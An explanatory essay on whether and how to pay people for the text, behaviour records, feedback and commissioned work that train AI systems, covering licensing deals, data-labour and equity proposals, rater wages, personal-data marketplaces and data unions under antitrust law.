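# Paying people for the data and feedback that train AI systems

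## What people contribute to AI systems and how they can be paid

Companies build AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by training software on enormous collections of text, pictures, sound and recorded activity, most of which people made. Some wrote articles, forum posts or code long before anyone thought of using them this way. Others clicked on search results, chatted with a bot or did paid work grading a model's answers. Few of them have received money from the companies that used their contributions. Since about 2013, technologists, economists and politicians have proposed ways to pay them, from hourly wages to an equal cheque for every resident of a state, while others have argued that nobody owes them anything.

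### What people supply, and when developers use it

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (words or pieces of words), more than a billion images and more than a million hours of audio. Much of this is **content that already existed**, including Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected between roughly March 2013 and May 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists licensed datasets and physical texts that the company acquired.

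Neither company names the websites. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that none of the developers whose summaries it had found named them either, so a blogger cannot tell from these documents whether she is a contributor.

Existing content goes mainly into pretraining, the first stage of building a model. The model predicts the next word of a text, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve later predictions, repeating this over trillions of words. Nobody has to label the text. People often confuse this use with live retrieval, in which a chatbot with web access fetches a page when a user asks a question and quotes it or draws on it in the answer. Live retrieval doesn't change the model. OpenAI says its partnerships with content owners may include the right to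 display their material to users, so a deal that newspapers describe as a sale of training data may partly be a sale of display rights. The difference between the two uses matters a lot for payment, because a company can count how often it fetched an article but has no such count for an article used in pretraining.

**Traces of behaviour** are records people leave while doing something else. Search engines and recommendation systems rely on clicks and views. Chatbot developers also train on conversations. OpenAI says it may use individuals' exchanges with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their settings. Until 25 September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had switched the setting on; now it may do so unless the user switches it off, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Many people supply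 such data without knowing it. *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of reCAPTCHA, which asks web visitors to pick out pictures to prove they are human and also uses their answers as image labels. The paper defines data labour as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation", whether or not people know they are doing it or are paid for it.

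**Human feedback** is part of post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Some people write example answers for the model to imitate. Others rank or score its answers, commonly for informativeness, coherence and factual accuracy, according to *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of research on models' false statements. Engineers then train a second model to predict those scores, and use its predictions to train the first model to give answers that people would rate highly. Paid raters also help developers test what a finished model can do and how it misbehaves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make the model fail) as work the company buys through data platforms.

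The last kind is **commissioned data**, which developers order because it does not exist yet. OpenAI says it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), explains the demand. A computer can test whether a piece of code runs, so models can learn programming by trial and error, but no automatic test can tell whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. Developers have therefore spent billions of dollars having professionals write the tests. The feature follows a former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who took work through Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for these projects. She and several hundred others spent hours on each task, writing a question a user might ask, then an ideal answer, then a detailed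 checklist of what made the answer ideal.

The four kinds of contribution overlap in practice. On her next project Katya graded real conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English from Malaysia and Vietnam. Each graded conversation contained two kinds of contribution, a trace of the user's behaviour and Katya's feedback, and Mercor paid only for the feedback.

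Developers also train on synthetic data, which AI models generate. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to produce some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. Those models learned from human data, so the question of payment remains, though synthetic data adds a step between the contributor and the product.

### Choices in designing a payment

Any scheme for paying contributors must specify who pays whom, from what funds, when, and by what unit. Existing arrangements differ on nearly all of these points. The first five rows below follow examples from *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025). The last row is a hypothetical tax that *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends* (Vincent and Hecht, 2023) uses as an illustration.

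| Arrangement | Who pays | Unit | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins book licences | AI developer | Per title | Author and publisher, half each |
| Google's licence for Reddit posts | Google | Per year | Reddit |
| Le Monde's AI licensing | AI developers | Share of the licensing revenue | The newspaper, with 25% for its journalists |
| Expert work through Mercor | AI developers | Per hour | The expert, with a fee on top for Mercor |
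| Free chatbots and apps | The provider, in kind | Access to the service | Each user |
| Tax on AI revenue, divided equally | The state | Per head | Every resident |

Reddit and HarperCollins are both aggregators, meaning firms that hold many people's work and can sell it in bulk. The table shows that they treat those people very differently.

Who bears the risk depends on where the money comes from. A company with $10 billion in sales and no profit owes $100 million under a 1% levy on revenue but nothing under a levy on profit. Shares give contributors a claim on future growth but can become worthless. Some online platforms pay in tokens, meaning tradable digital units that the platform issues, not units of text. A platform can pay this way before it has earned anything, but users can turn the tokens into money only if someone wants to buy them.

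With payment in advance, the contributor agrees a price before the developer uses the data, and so can refuse. Retroactive payment, which Vincent and Hecht call a data dividend, covers data that a developer has already used. Only retroactive payment can compensate people for data already used to train today's models. The distinction depends on when the developer uses the data, not when people wrote it. Reddit's users wrote many of their posts years ago, but Google's yearly fee is payment in advance because it buys access from the date of the deal.

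Payment per item suits contributions that come in clear pieces. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found prices of €0.30 to €2 for a music track and $1 to $4 for a minute of video. Payment per hour suits commissioned work and feedback. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers in October 2026, which is near the top of a very wide range. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised rates from the platforms' public job boards. For jobs in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, it put the typical offer on 4 December 2026 at $300 an hour on the best-paying platform and $24 on the lowest-paying. Advertised rates are also a poor guide to yearly income because projects can end early. Mercor, for example, cancelled Katya's first project within days of her starting it.

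Neither unit fits traces of behaviour well. Vincent and Hecht point out that a developer cannot order 100 search logs the way it orders 100 labelled images, because the logs are valuable only as records of what people do unprompted. It could instead pay for access to a year of someone's ordinary activity. Payment per use fits live retrieval, where uses can be counted. Payment per head avoids counting, but Vincent and Hecht observe that it still assigns a value to each person's data. For example, dividing a Californian tax equally among Californians gives each resident's data a value of one and everyone else's a value of zero.

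### Reuse, and the value of the last item

Data is awkward to price partly because using it does not use it up. Any number of companies can train on the same medical records or driving logs at the same time. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) concludes that society may gain when many firms share data widely, but that firms may hoard it for fear of helping a rival. In the paper's model, giving consumers the property rights over their data comes close to the best outcome, because people weigh their privacy against the income from selling to many buyers.

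Reuse still has limits. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that data ages, and that test questions lose their value once they leak into training sets, because a model can then score well by having seen the answers. Data is also hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge a dataset without looking at it, and anyone who has looked at it can keep a copy. The labour behind data can't be reused. A lawyer's checklist can be used for a hundred models, but the lawyer can spend the hour it took to write only once. This is one reason people are paid for commissioned work but mostly not for old web pages.

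The second feature is diminishing returns, meaning that the more data a developer already has, the less one more item adds. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in the number of documents adds $1 billion to the value of a model. Ten billion documents are then worth $10 billion, or a dollar each on average, but the last document adds only about four cents. If the developer pays each contributor what their document adds to all the others, it pays about $430 million in total and keeps more than 95% of the value, although there would be no model without the documents.

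Under the same assumptions, if nine-tenths of the contributors withdraw together, the model loses $1 billion of its value, more than twice the sum of their separate four-cent contributions. Payments can therefore differ sharply depending on whether a scheme's designers start from the value of one person's data or of everybody's. Real data is less uniform than this, since a document on a subject that hardly anyone else covers can add far more than the average one.

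The same contrast appeared in a lawsuit that thirteen authors brought against Meta for training on pirated copies of their books. An expert witness for Meta testified that a single book changed the model's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06%, which the expert called no different from noise, in a passage that Vincent discussed on his blog. Judge Vince Chhabria decided the case in Meta's favour in 2025 on the evidence before him, but he also wrote that companies expected such products to earn them "billions, even trillions, of dollars", as Publishers Weekly reported. Both statements can be true, because the expert was measuring the effect of one additional book and the judge was describing the total value of the products.

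### From Lanier's book to the licensing deals

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier popularized the idea of paying people for their data in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). In the introduction, which Gizmodo published as *Jaron Lanier wants you to get money for your Instagram photos*, he compared Kodak, which once employed more than 140,000 people, with Instagram, which had thirteen employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars in 2012. Lanier argued that Instagram's value came from its millions of unpaid users, and he wanted networks to pay them real money. He told Nieman Lab, for *Jaron Lanier wants to build a new middle class on micropayments* (2013), that he had in mind freelancing that earns people wealth as well as income.

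Lanier and four co-authors also made the case in a short economics paper. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argued that companies should treat user data at least partly as work. Gavin Newsom, the new governor of California, took up the idea in his *State of the State* address on 12 February 2019. He said that consumers should "share in the wealth that is created from their data" and that he had asked his staff for a proposal for a "Data Dividend". KQED's *Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Users to Profit From Online Data* noted that he did not indicate whether he meant a tax on technology companies, a refund to individuals or something else.

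Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the argument had mostly concerned clicks, photos and personal details. It then shifted to writing and art, and AI developers began to pay for such material, though most of the money went to companies. The Associated Press, News Corp and Reddit were among those that signed licensing deals. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 publicly disclosed data deals. News made up the largest group, with 26, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24. Commissioning work for AI training has since become a business of its own, and Mercor, a company in that business, says that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week.

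There are six competing positions on whether and how to pay people for the data that trains AI systems. The first is to treat supplying data as work and pay individuals wages for it, or give them part-ownership of what it helps to build. The second is for people to pool their data in unions that negotiate for all their members. The third, which many publishers, forums and picture libraries have chosen, is licensing, in which whoever holds the content sells access to it. The fourth is an equal public dividend, in which a government shares out some of the income from AI regardless of who supplied what. The fifth is token rewards, in which a platform pays users in the platform's own currency for posting, voting or handing over data. Finally, some people argue that developers should pay nothing for most data, because people already get useful services in return and any single item is worth very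 little.

The disagreement is partly about values, but it also involves four questions of fact. The first is whether one person's contribution can be measured, which is necessary for paying people according to what they contributed but not for paying an equal dividend. The second is who ends up with the money from licensing deals, which pay the rights holder, and how much of it reaches the people who made the material. The third is how much of the payout for posting and voting goes to bots, which the rewards attract, and to users who already own many tokens, whom the rewards favour where votes depend on holdings. Payment also changes what people produce, and Vincent and Hecht expect that people's recorded behaviour would look different if companies paid for it. The fourth question is whether that would give developers better training data or a lot of filler.

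## The case for paying individuals as data workers and part-owners

When someone rates a film online or answers a question on a forum, the company that runs the site keeps the record and usually regards it as its own product, obtained by watching people who didn't mind. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that the record is partly the user's work, and that buyers normally pay for work. Two of the idea's best-known advocates, the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl (also one of Arrieta-Ibarra's co-authors), made the case at greater length in *Radical Markets* (2018). They likened data work to housework and to the cultural contributions of African Americans, which other people had long enjoyed and taken for granted.

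### Why companies pay nothing for most data

The argument starts from the fact that millions of people supply data, but only a few companies can collect it and turn it into something valuable. Economists call a market with one or very few buyers a monopsony. Suppose an hour of careful photo labelling is worth $10 to a company, and 1,000 people would each do an hour. One would do it for a cent, the next for two cents, and so on up to $10. If many companies wanted the labels, they would bid the wage up towards $10 and nearly everyone would work. A company with no rivals makes the most by offering $5. It gets 500 hours and keeps $5 on each, or $2,500 in total. At $6 it would get 600 hours but keep only $4 on each, or $2,400. With a single buyer, then, the wage is about half what it would be under competition, and about half of the useful work isn't done.

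This model predicts a low wage, but most users get no wage at all. At a price of zero, nobody in the example would label anything. People supply clicks and searches for nothing because they want something else. Someone who searches for a train timetable wants the timetable, and the search company gets a record of the search whether or not it pays. The zero price therefore depends on data being a by-product as well as on the small number of buyers, so more competition would help less than the word monopsony suggests. Ten search engines would each still receive their visitors' queries, and none would have to worry about losing one visitor. They might offer users a little to switch, as Microsoft does by giving people reward points for searching with Bing.

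Some data is a free by-product of what people already do, but other valuable data takes effort to produce. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that treating data as free reduces people's incentive to make it. A person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot will usually rephrase the question or give up. If the company paid her, she might write down what was wrong and what a right answer would look like. They argue that treating data as free also sends most of the gains from the data economy to companies and makes people fear automation more than they need to. A translator whose old translations helped train a translation system sees it only as a rival. If she earned something from it, she would have a reason to want it to work well.

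Events since 2018 have supported the point about incentives. AI developers found that they couldn't get enough good feedback for free, and they now buy it by the hour, sometimes at very high prices. But they started paying without a movement of data workers forcing them to, which narrows the argument. Developers pay for work that people would not otherwise do. They mostly don't pay for behaviour records or existing writing. The incentive argument is weaker for these, since payment can't improve a forum post from 2015. The case for paying its writer rests on fairness, or on the worry that people will stop posting.

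One objection is that data has diminishing returns, so the right price for one more person's clicks is zero. Posner and Weyl answered that as machine learning solves easier problems, it is applied to harder ones that need much more data, so extra data can become valuable again. That may well be right about data in general, but it doesn't follow that any one person's data becomes valuable, and a company negotiating with one person will care only about the value of that person's data.

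For this reason, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues don't expect the companies to change on their own. They point out that paying would go against the dominant buyers' near-term interests, and they look to what economists call countervailing power, a force on the sellers' side large enough to match the buyers. They suggest competition between buyers, regulation, and a "data labor movement". This last idea has led to the proposals for data unions.

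### Is browsing the web work?

Many people find the idea of a wage for web searches absurd. We ordinarily call something work if it takes priority over other things and takes some effort. Finishing a client's accounts gives a father a reason to be late for dinner, but scrolling through videos doesn't, even if a recommendation system is learning from how long he pauses on each one. Scrolling also doesn't take the kind of skill or effort that people expect to be paid for. A plumber who looks up a part number is working for his customer, but he wouldn't think of himself as also working for Google.

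The objection is a serious problem for Li, Vincent and colleagues' broad definition of data labour, which includes people who don't know they are doing it. It applies much less to other kinds of contribution, because writing a careful answer on a programming forum, captioning photographs and correcting an encyclopedia all clearly take effort.

Defenders can also reply that the law protects workers because most of them bargain from a weak position, not because work is tiring. Most people can get the steady income they need only by selling their labour, and an employer can usually do without any one employee more easily than the employee can do without the job. Employment contracts also let the employer decide later much of what the work will involve, which leaves room for abuse. Users of online services are in a similar position. Nearly everyone has to use some of these services. Losing one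 user makes practically no difference to the company, while a user who leaves may lose her contacts, her old photographs or years of email. The terms of service are open-ended too, since companies keep data partly because they may find a new use for it, as they did with training AI models.

If the reply succeeds, it makes a strong case for giving users some of what workers have, such as the ability to act together and to withhold what they supply, but a weaker case for a wage. Bank customers and tenants also deal with large organisations on standard terms they can't negotiate, and the law protects them without anyone paying them. Users differ from bank customers in that they supply something the company uses to make its product, and defenders of data as labour need to rely on that difference when they ask for money. There are also practical difficulties, since a minimum wage requires a count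 of hours and nobody can say how many hours a year of search history took to make.

### A share in the model instead of a wage

Some of the same people now favour ownership over wages. The most detailed corporate version of that idea came from inside Anthropic, whose leaders were reading an internal memo titled "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers" in the summer of 2021, a few months after the company was founded. The memo became public as an exhibit in Bartz v. Anthropic, the lawsuit authors brought over the company's use of their books. The fullest account of the memo is *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) by RadicalxChange, an advocacy group that Weyl founded. The group has campaigned for paying data producers for years, so it is not neutral.

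According to this account, the memo's author thought that AI companies were training models on the work of very many people, keeping the profits, and in the long run making that work obsolete. If nothing changed, the author expected AI companies to become more unpopular but keep taking the data, angry creators to try to block access to their work, and governments to crack down, probably on AI in general rather than on this problem.

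The memo proposed instead treating a trained model as something like a company. The people who supplied the data would hold equity in proportion to their contribution and receive a fraction of the model's profits. The author called this "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age". AI companies would at first grant the shares voluntarily, and the author hoped that the practice would become a norm and, eventually, a legal right.

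Supporters prefer shares to a basic income funded by taxes on AI because politicians could end the income more easily than they could take away shares people already own. RadicalxChange adds that creators with a stake would have a reason to offer their work instead of hiding it, and that part-owners would be less likely to resent AI.

Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, co-founder Chris Olah and researcher Andy Jones wrote notes in the memo's margins. Amodei thought that the industry might arrive at such an arrangement eventually, "but not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony", and that the hope was to skip that stage by proposing the end result at the start. RadicalxChange's March newsletter, *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026), also quotes him describing the goal as "a quasi-market equilibrium designed to artfully counter the concentration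 of wealth" and worrying that "collective action problems or blunt government action" might prevent it. Jones compared the arrangement to farming and forestry, where many small producers supply something essential and the structure of the market stops any one buyer from taking all the value. The newsletter credits the whole memo to Amodei, but the later essay says that nobody outside Anthropic knows who wrote it, which seems the safer account.

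As a hypothetical example, if a model earned $10 billion in profit over its life and contributors owned 20% of it, they would receive $2 billion. Split equally among 100 million contributors, that would be $20 each. If payments instead matched contributions, and one-tenth of the contributors supplied nine-tenths of the value, those 10 million people would get $180 each and the other 90 million a little over $2. RadicalxChange expects payments to concentrate in roughly this way, on data that measurably improves a model. It relies on a method by Weyl and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez for estimating how much each kind of source contributed. Under that approach, ownership could give a modest income to people whose work is unusually useful, but most people would receive very little.

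Unlike a cash payment, equity also requires deciding what the contributor owns. Developers replace their models quickly, and a share in a single model would stop paying when the company retired it, even if that model had produced training data for its successor, as OpenAI's GPT-5 models did for GPT-6 Astra. To keep paying, the share would have to carry over to later models, with new contributors diluting it each time, or be a share in the company.

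Another risk is that people will sell their shares. RadicalxChange itself opposes giving individuals shares in AI companies to give the public a stake. It cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government distributed shares in state enterprises to every citizen and well-placed buyers soon acquired them cheaply. The essay is discussing shares for the whole public, not for data contributors, but I see no reason why a photographer with $20 of equity would hold on to it any longer. Restricting sales would fix this but would make the shares less useful to anyone who needs money now.

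No AI company has adopted the memo's proposal or, according to RadicalxChange, publicly proposed anything like it. Anthropic has instead defended its use of training data as fair use, a doctrine in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the company repeated this defense in the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026, while warning investors that it might be liable for copyright infringement. In 2025 Anthropic did agree to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle authors' claims about pirated copies in the Bartz case. The settlement paid them cash for how the company had obtained the books and gave them no share in any model.

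RadicalxChange's explanation is that no company can afford to pay for data while its competitors train on the same material for free. This is more convincing for cash than for equity, which costs the company no cash and instead dilutes existing shareholders. Start-ups routinely give employees a sizeable portion of their shares, and this hasn't driven them out of business. But employees get shares because they could work elsewhere, while a blogger whose posts are already in the training set has nothing left to withhold. I think this lack of leverage explains the memo's fate better than competition does, and it suggests that people who haven't yet contributed have the best chance of getting equity.

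### How companies buy feedback and expert work

People who grade answers and write examples to order already receive wages for it. This is the closest existing arrangement to what the data-as-labour school asked for.

A typical job starts when a developer finds that its model is weak at something, such as writing contracts. The developer writes instructions and hires a platform like Mercor to find people. The platform advertises for lawyers, checks their credentials, and usually gives them a test or an interview, which software may conduct. Those who pass sign up as independent contractors, not employees, and read the guidelines, which can be long. They then do the tasks on a website. A lawyer might compare two draft contracts and explain which is better, or write a question, an ideal answer and a checklist, as Katya did.

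A more senior contributor may check the work and send it back. The platform may also give the same task to several people and compare their answers, or include questions whose answers it already knows. Some platforms pay for every hour logged, others only for tasks that pass the check. The developer can use the finished data as often as it likes, and the contributor ordinarily keeps no rights in it.

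Advertised rates for this work are high and vary widely. AITraining.jobs found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For each field, the table gives the median rate offered, not earned, on the best-paying and worst-paying platforms.

| Field | Platforms compared | Highest median offer | Lowest median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | 15 | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
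| Finance and accounting | 17 | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | 11 | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | 18 | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Mathematics and science jobs open to US residents had a median rate of $90 an hour across all platforms. The median for adversarial testing was also $90, though Mercor's was $50 and its rival AfterQuery offered $150. PYMNTS, citing an October 2026 Bloomberg report, gives rates of $170 an hour for specialists in condensed-matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. It also reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

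Some of these gaps must come from differences in the work, since one platform may want a surgeon and another a nursing student. The worker's country matters too. In law, medicine and finance, the lowest median offer is $24 when AITraining.jobs counts only jobs open to Americans, but $12, at Welo Data, when it counts jobs worldwide. The site attributes the wider gap between platforms partly to where they hire.

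Although 18 platforms recruit software specialists, many of them buy on behalf of the same few AI developers, so the market could still resemble a monopsony. This matters little to a doctor with a well-paid alternative, because a platform has to offer enough to draw her away from her patients. Someone without such an alternative is much more exposed to buyers' power to hold down pay.

Unpaid time also makes an advertised rate a poor guide to what people earn. Suppose a platform offers $60 an hour, and a contributor spends four unpaid hours on the test and guidelines, 20 hours on paid work, and six unpaid hours at her desk waiting for tasks. She earns $1,200 in 30 hours, or $40 an hour. If the client cancels the project after five paid hours, and she has spent the same ten unpaid hours, she earns $300 in 15 hours, or $20 an hour. Katya's first project for Mercor ended early in this way.

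The best measurement of unpaid time comes from older and simpler work. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Kotaro Hara and colleagues, 2018) studied a marketplace where companies post small tasks such as labelling a picture. It covered 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers and included the time they spent looking for tasks and working on ones that they abandoned or the client rejected. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average client paid more than $11 an hour, but the clients who paid least posted far more of the work. These figures don't measure what a lawyer earns from Surge AI in 2026, but they show how far a worker's earnings can fall below the pay a client offers. I expect the gap to be largest where workers are easiest to replace.

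Conditions in poorer countries can be much worse than the job boards suggest. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in TIME on workers in Kenya who had labelled passages for OpenAI, many describing sexual abuse and violence, so that the company could train a system to filter such material. Their employer, an outsourcing company called Sama, paid them between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. OpenAI's contract set a rate of $12.50 an hour, so workers took home between a tenth and a sixth of the fee. Sama said the fee also had to cover buildings, benefits and other costs. Several workers told Perrigo that the material had left them with lasting distress.

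People are already paid for data work, and some professionals are paid very well. Advocates of data as labour can fairly say this proves that people will produce better data for money. But these wages have not brought workers the bargaining power that advocates expected, or any ownership. A doctor's checklist may go on improving models for years after her last payment, and possibly help automate part of her job. She is in a much better position than a blogger to ask for a share, because the developer cannot get the next checklist without her or someone like her.

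### Selling your own data

Other companies offer to buy data that people already generate. In August 2026 a start-up called Verb launched a marketplace for data on people's browsing, shopping and social media activity. According to International Business Times' *A New Startup Wants To Pay People For Their Personal Data* (2026), users install a tracking app on their phones, choose which categories of data to share and with which buyers, and set their own price. The buyers include AI developers. Verb's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, says that people can now make money from something they have given away for decades.

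Being able to name a price gives most people selling their data little advantage. If a developer wants the shopping records of 10,000 people and a million have offered theirs, it can buy the 10,000 cheapest. Someone with an unusual occupation or a rare language might hold out for more, but most sellers will have to match the lowest offers.

Earlier offers give an idea of the amounts. TechCrunch reported in 2019 that Facebook was paying people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install an app that gave it a very detailed view of their phone use. Facebook wanted the data for market research, not to train AI, but Verb's users would hand over similar data. In 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anker, which makes Eufy security cameras, had offered customers $2 for each video of someone stealing a parcel or trying car doors, to train its detection software.

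People have earned more for recorded speech. Neon, which became one of the most popular apps on Apple's App Store in September 2025, paid users 30 cents a minute, or $18 an hour, for calls to other Neon users, and up to $30 a day for calls to anyone else. It sold the recordings to AI companies. Within days, TechCrunch's reporters found that a logged-in user could access other people's phone numbers, recordings and transcripts, and Neon's founder took the service offline.

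Personal data is rarely about one person, and this problem is harder to fix than a security flaw. A chat involves at least two people, and a shopping history can reveal a partner's illness. *Too Much Data* (2022), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, models how this affects prices. If your friends' data already reveals most of what a company wants to know about you, refusing to sell protects little, so you may as well accept a small sum. When everyone reasons this way, the price falls well below what people would accept if they could all refuse together. A low price then doesn't show that people care little about their privacy, and a willing seller may still be worse off than if the market didn't exist.

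The marketplaces' payments also fit neither of the theories above. The seller gets a single sum for a recording that the buyer can use for any number of models, so she has no continuing stake. She also has no wage that rises with her hours, except in cases like Neon's, where she can earn more by talking for longer.

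## The case for bargaining through data unions

A seller on a marketplace like Verb can name her own price, but a buyer who finds it too high will take someone else's records. She would do better if all the other sellers held out for the same price, which is what data unions try to organise. Members give the union either their data or the right to decide who may use it. Members or their elected representatives decide what to ask for, which can be money, limits on use, or both. The union then negotiates with an AI developer for everyone. If the talks fail, it withholds all of its members' data at once, which advocates call a data strike. If they succeed, it collects any payment, deducts its costs and divides the rest among the members.

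One person who withholds her data achieves very little, even if she cares only about privacy, because a company can still make good guesses about her from the records of similar people. In the law review article *Data Unions*, Freedman (2023) therefore wants unions to give people a say in how companies use data, but opposes using them to collect a wage, since payment could tempt people to give up even more privacy. Most other advocates want both money and control, but these goals can conflict, because a union that permits more uses of data usually has more money to share among its members.

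### A market that pays nothing for information

The most ambitious argument for collective bargaining is in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025), a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. (Matt Prewitt is a co-founder of RadicalxChange.) The argument starts from the fact that information is expensive to produce and almost free to copy. A reporter may spend a month on an investigation whose findings any website can repeat in an hour. Competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of making one more copy, which for information is close to zero.

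Societies have kept people producing information by interfering with that market. Copyright and patents restrict copying, governments fund research, and some companies keep their discoveries secret or are large enough to profit from them anyway. Producers have also been protected because few people could extract the useful part of a long technical report, even when it was public. Vincent and colleagues argue that AI removes this last protection, because a model can read every public report and extract the useful part, including the facts and ideas that copyright doesn't cover. They therefore expect producers to earn a shrinking share of what their information is worth, even if courts decide that developers need permission to train on it.

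The gains then go to whoever has the most capital to use information that is now available to everyone. Large firms keep their own research secret and find it profitable to merge. The paper calls the extreme result a "capital singularity", in which one or a few owners control most wealth and information. Volunteers may also stop writing free software or sharing their research once they see that their work mostly enriches a few companies.

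Information now tends to be either held privately by one company or public and free for anyone to exploit. Collective bargaining would add a middle option, in which trusted representatives hold the information and release it on agreed terms. They could limit what a developer builds with it, require reports on its use, and secure ongoing payments. The paper's abstract focuses on small and medium-sized producers, such as journalists, researchers and local news organisations.

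The argument is most convincing for information that nobody has produced yet, because payment can still affect whether someone produces it. The claim that cheaper analysis leads to a handful of owners is much more speculative, and the paper supports it with economic theory and history, not measurements. The paper rejects ordinary regulation partly because AI companies have so much political influence. That objection also applies to its own plan, which needs the same governments to change antitrust law, though this is a smaller request.

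The plan also has a drawback, because a union raises the price of data that could be shared for free. Jones and Tonetti found that society gains when many firms use the same data. A union that sells to every developer on the same terms would do fairly well by that standard, and certainly better than a company that keeps its data to itself. Vincent and colleagues suggest licences that leave data free for everyone except the market leaders, which would spare universities and start-ups the expense. They concede in a footnote that collective action could go too far and create a "labor cartel".

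### Antitrust law and the farmers' exemption

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices or organise a boycott. Unionised employees are exempt, but freelance illustrators are legally separate businesses. The Open Markets Institute's *A Roadmap to Sectoral Bargaining Through Parker Immunity* notes that the law often treats joint action by independent contractors as illegal collusion. If a thousand illustrators agreed not to license their pictures for less than $5 each, they could be accused of running a cartel against companies many thousands of times their size. Vincent and colleagues think fear of such a case may stop people from organising at all.

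Joint selling isn't always illegal. The American music-rights bodies ASCAP and BMI have sold joint licences to their members' songs for decades, under court supervision. A strike is legally riskier than joint selling, but it is what gives a union its power.

Farmers faced a similar problem a century ago, when railways and food processors were squeezing them on price. In 1922 Congress passed the Capper-Volstead Act, which lets competing farmers form cooperatives and agree on prices and marketing. The Justice Department describes the act's aim as redressing the effects of monopsony. *Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief for the Institute for Family Studies, cites the act as a precedent for a new kind of data association.

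The proposal would give data associations more power than farmers have, because the 1922 act lets farmers combine but doesn't require anyone to negotiate with them. An association could force a company to bargain if, for example, 25,000 of its members had accounts with that company. If the talks failed, each side would submit a final offer and a neutral panel would choose one. Both sides would have a reason to make moderate offers, since the panel would probably reject an extreme one. Arbitration would also help most data unions because a company could easily do without their members' data.

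Congress has considered narrower versions. In 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would have given news publishers a temporary exemption, but it didn't become law. The *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026*, introduced in the House on 10 June, would let musicians and songwriters bargain jointly with AI developers and jointly refuse to license their music. It would cover people who own their copyrights and earned less than $1 million from licensing them in the previous year, as well as small music businesses. *Indie Artists May Soon Negotiate Directly with AI, Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) lists the Recording Academy among the bill's supporters.

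The bill protects negotiations only if they involve nobody except the musicians and a "Dominant Online Music Distribution Platform", which it defines as a large streaming service. Read literally, this would leave talks with most AI companies unprotected, and perhaps also talks in which musicians use a professional negotiator. It is probably a drafting error. The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January.

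The Trump administration supports part of the idea. In March, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to consider letting rights holders negotiate together for payment from AI companies "without incurring antitrust liability". But it also said such a law shouldn't address when or whether a developer needs a licence. The administration believes that training on copyrighted work is legal, and in September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI on this point, according to *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026).

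If the courts agree with the administration, authors could jointly refuse permission without breaking the law, but developers wouldn't need their permission. A union could still bargain over material that developers can't get otherwise, such as unpublished archives. The framework mentions only rights holders, so it wouldn't help people who contribute clicks or chat logs.

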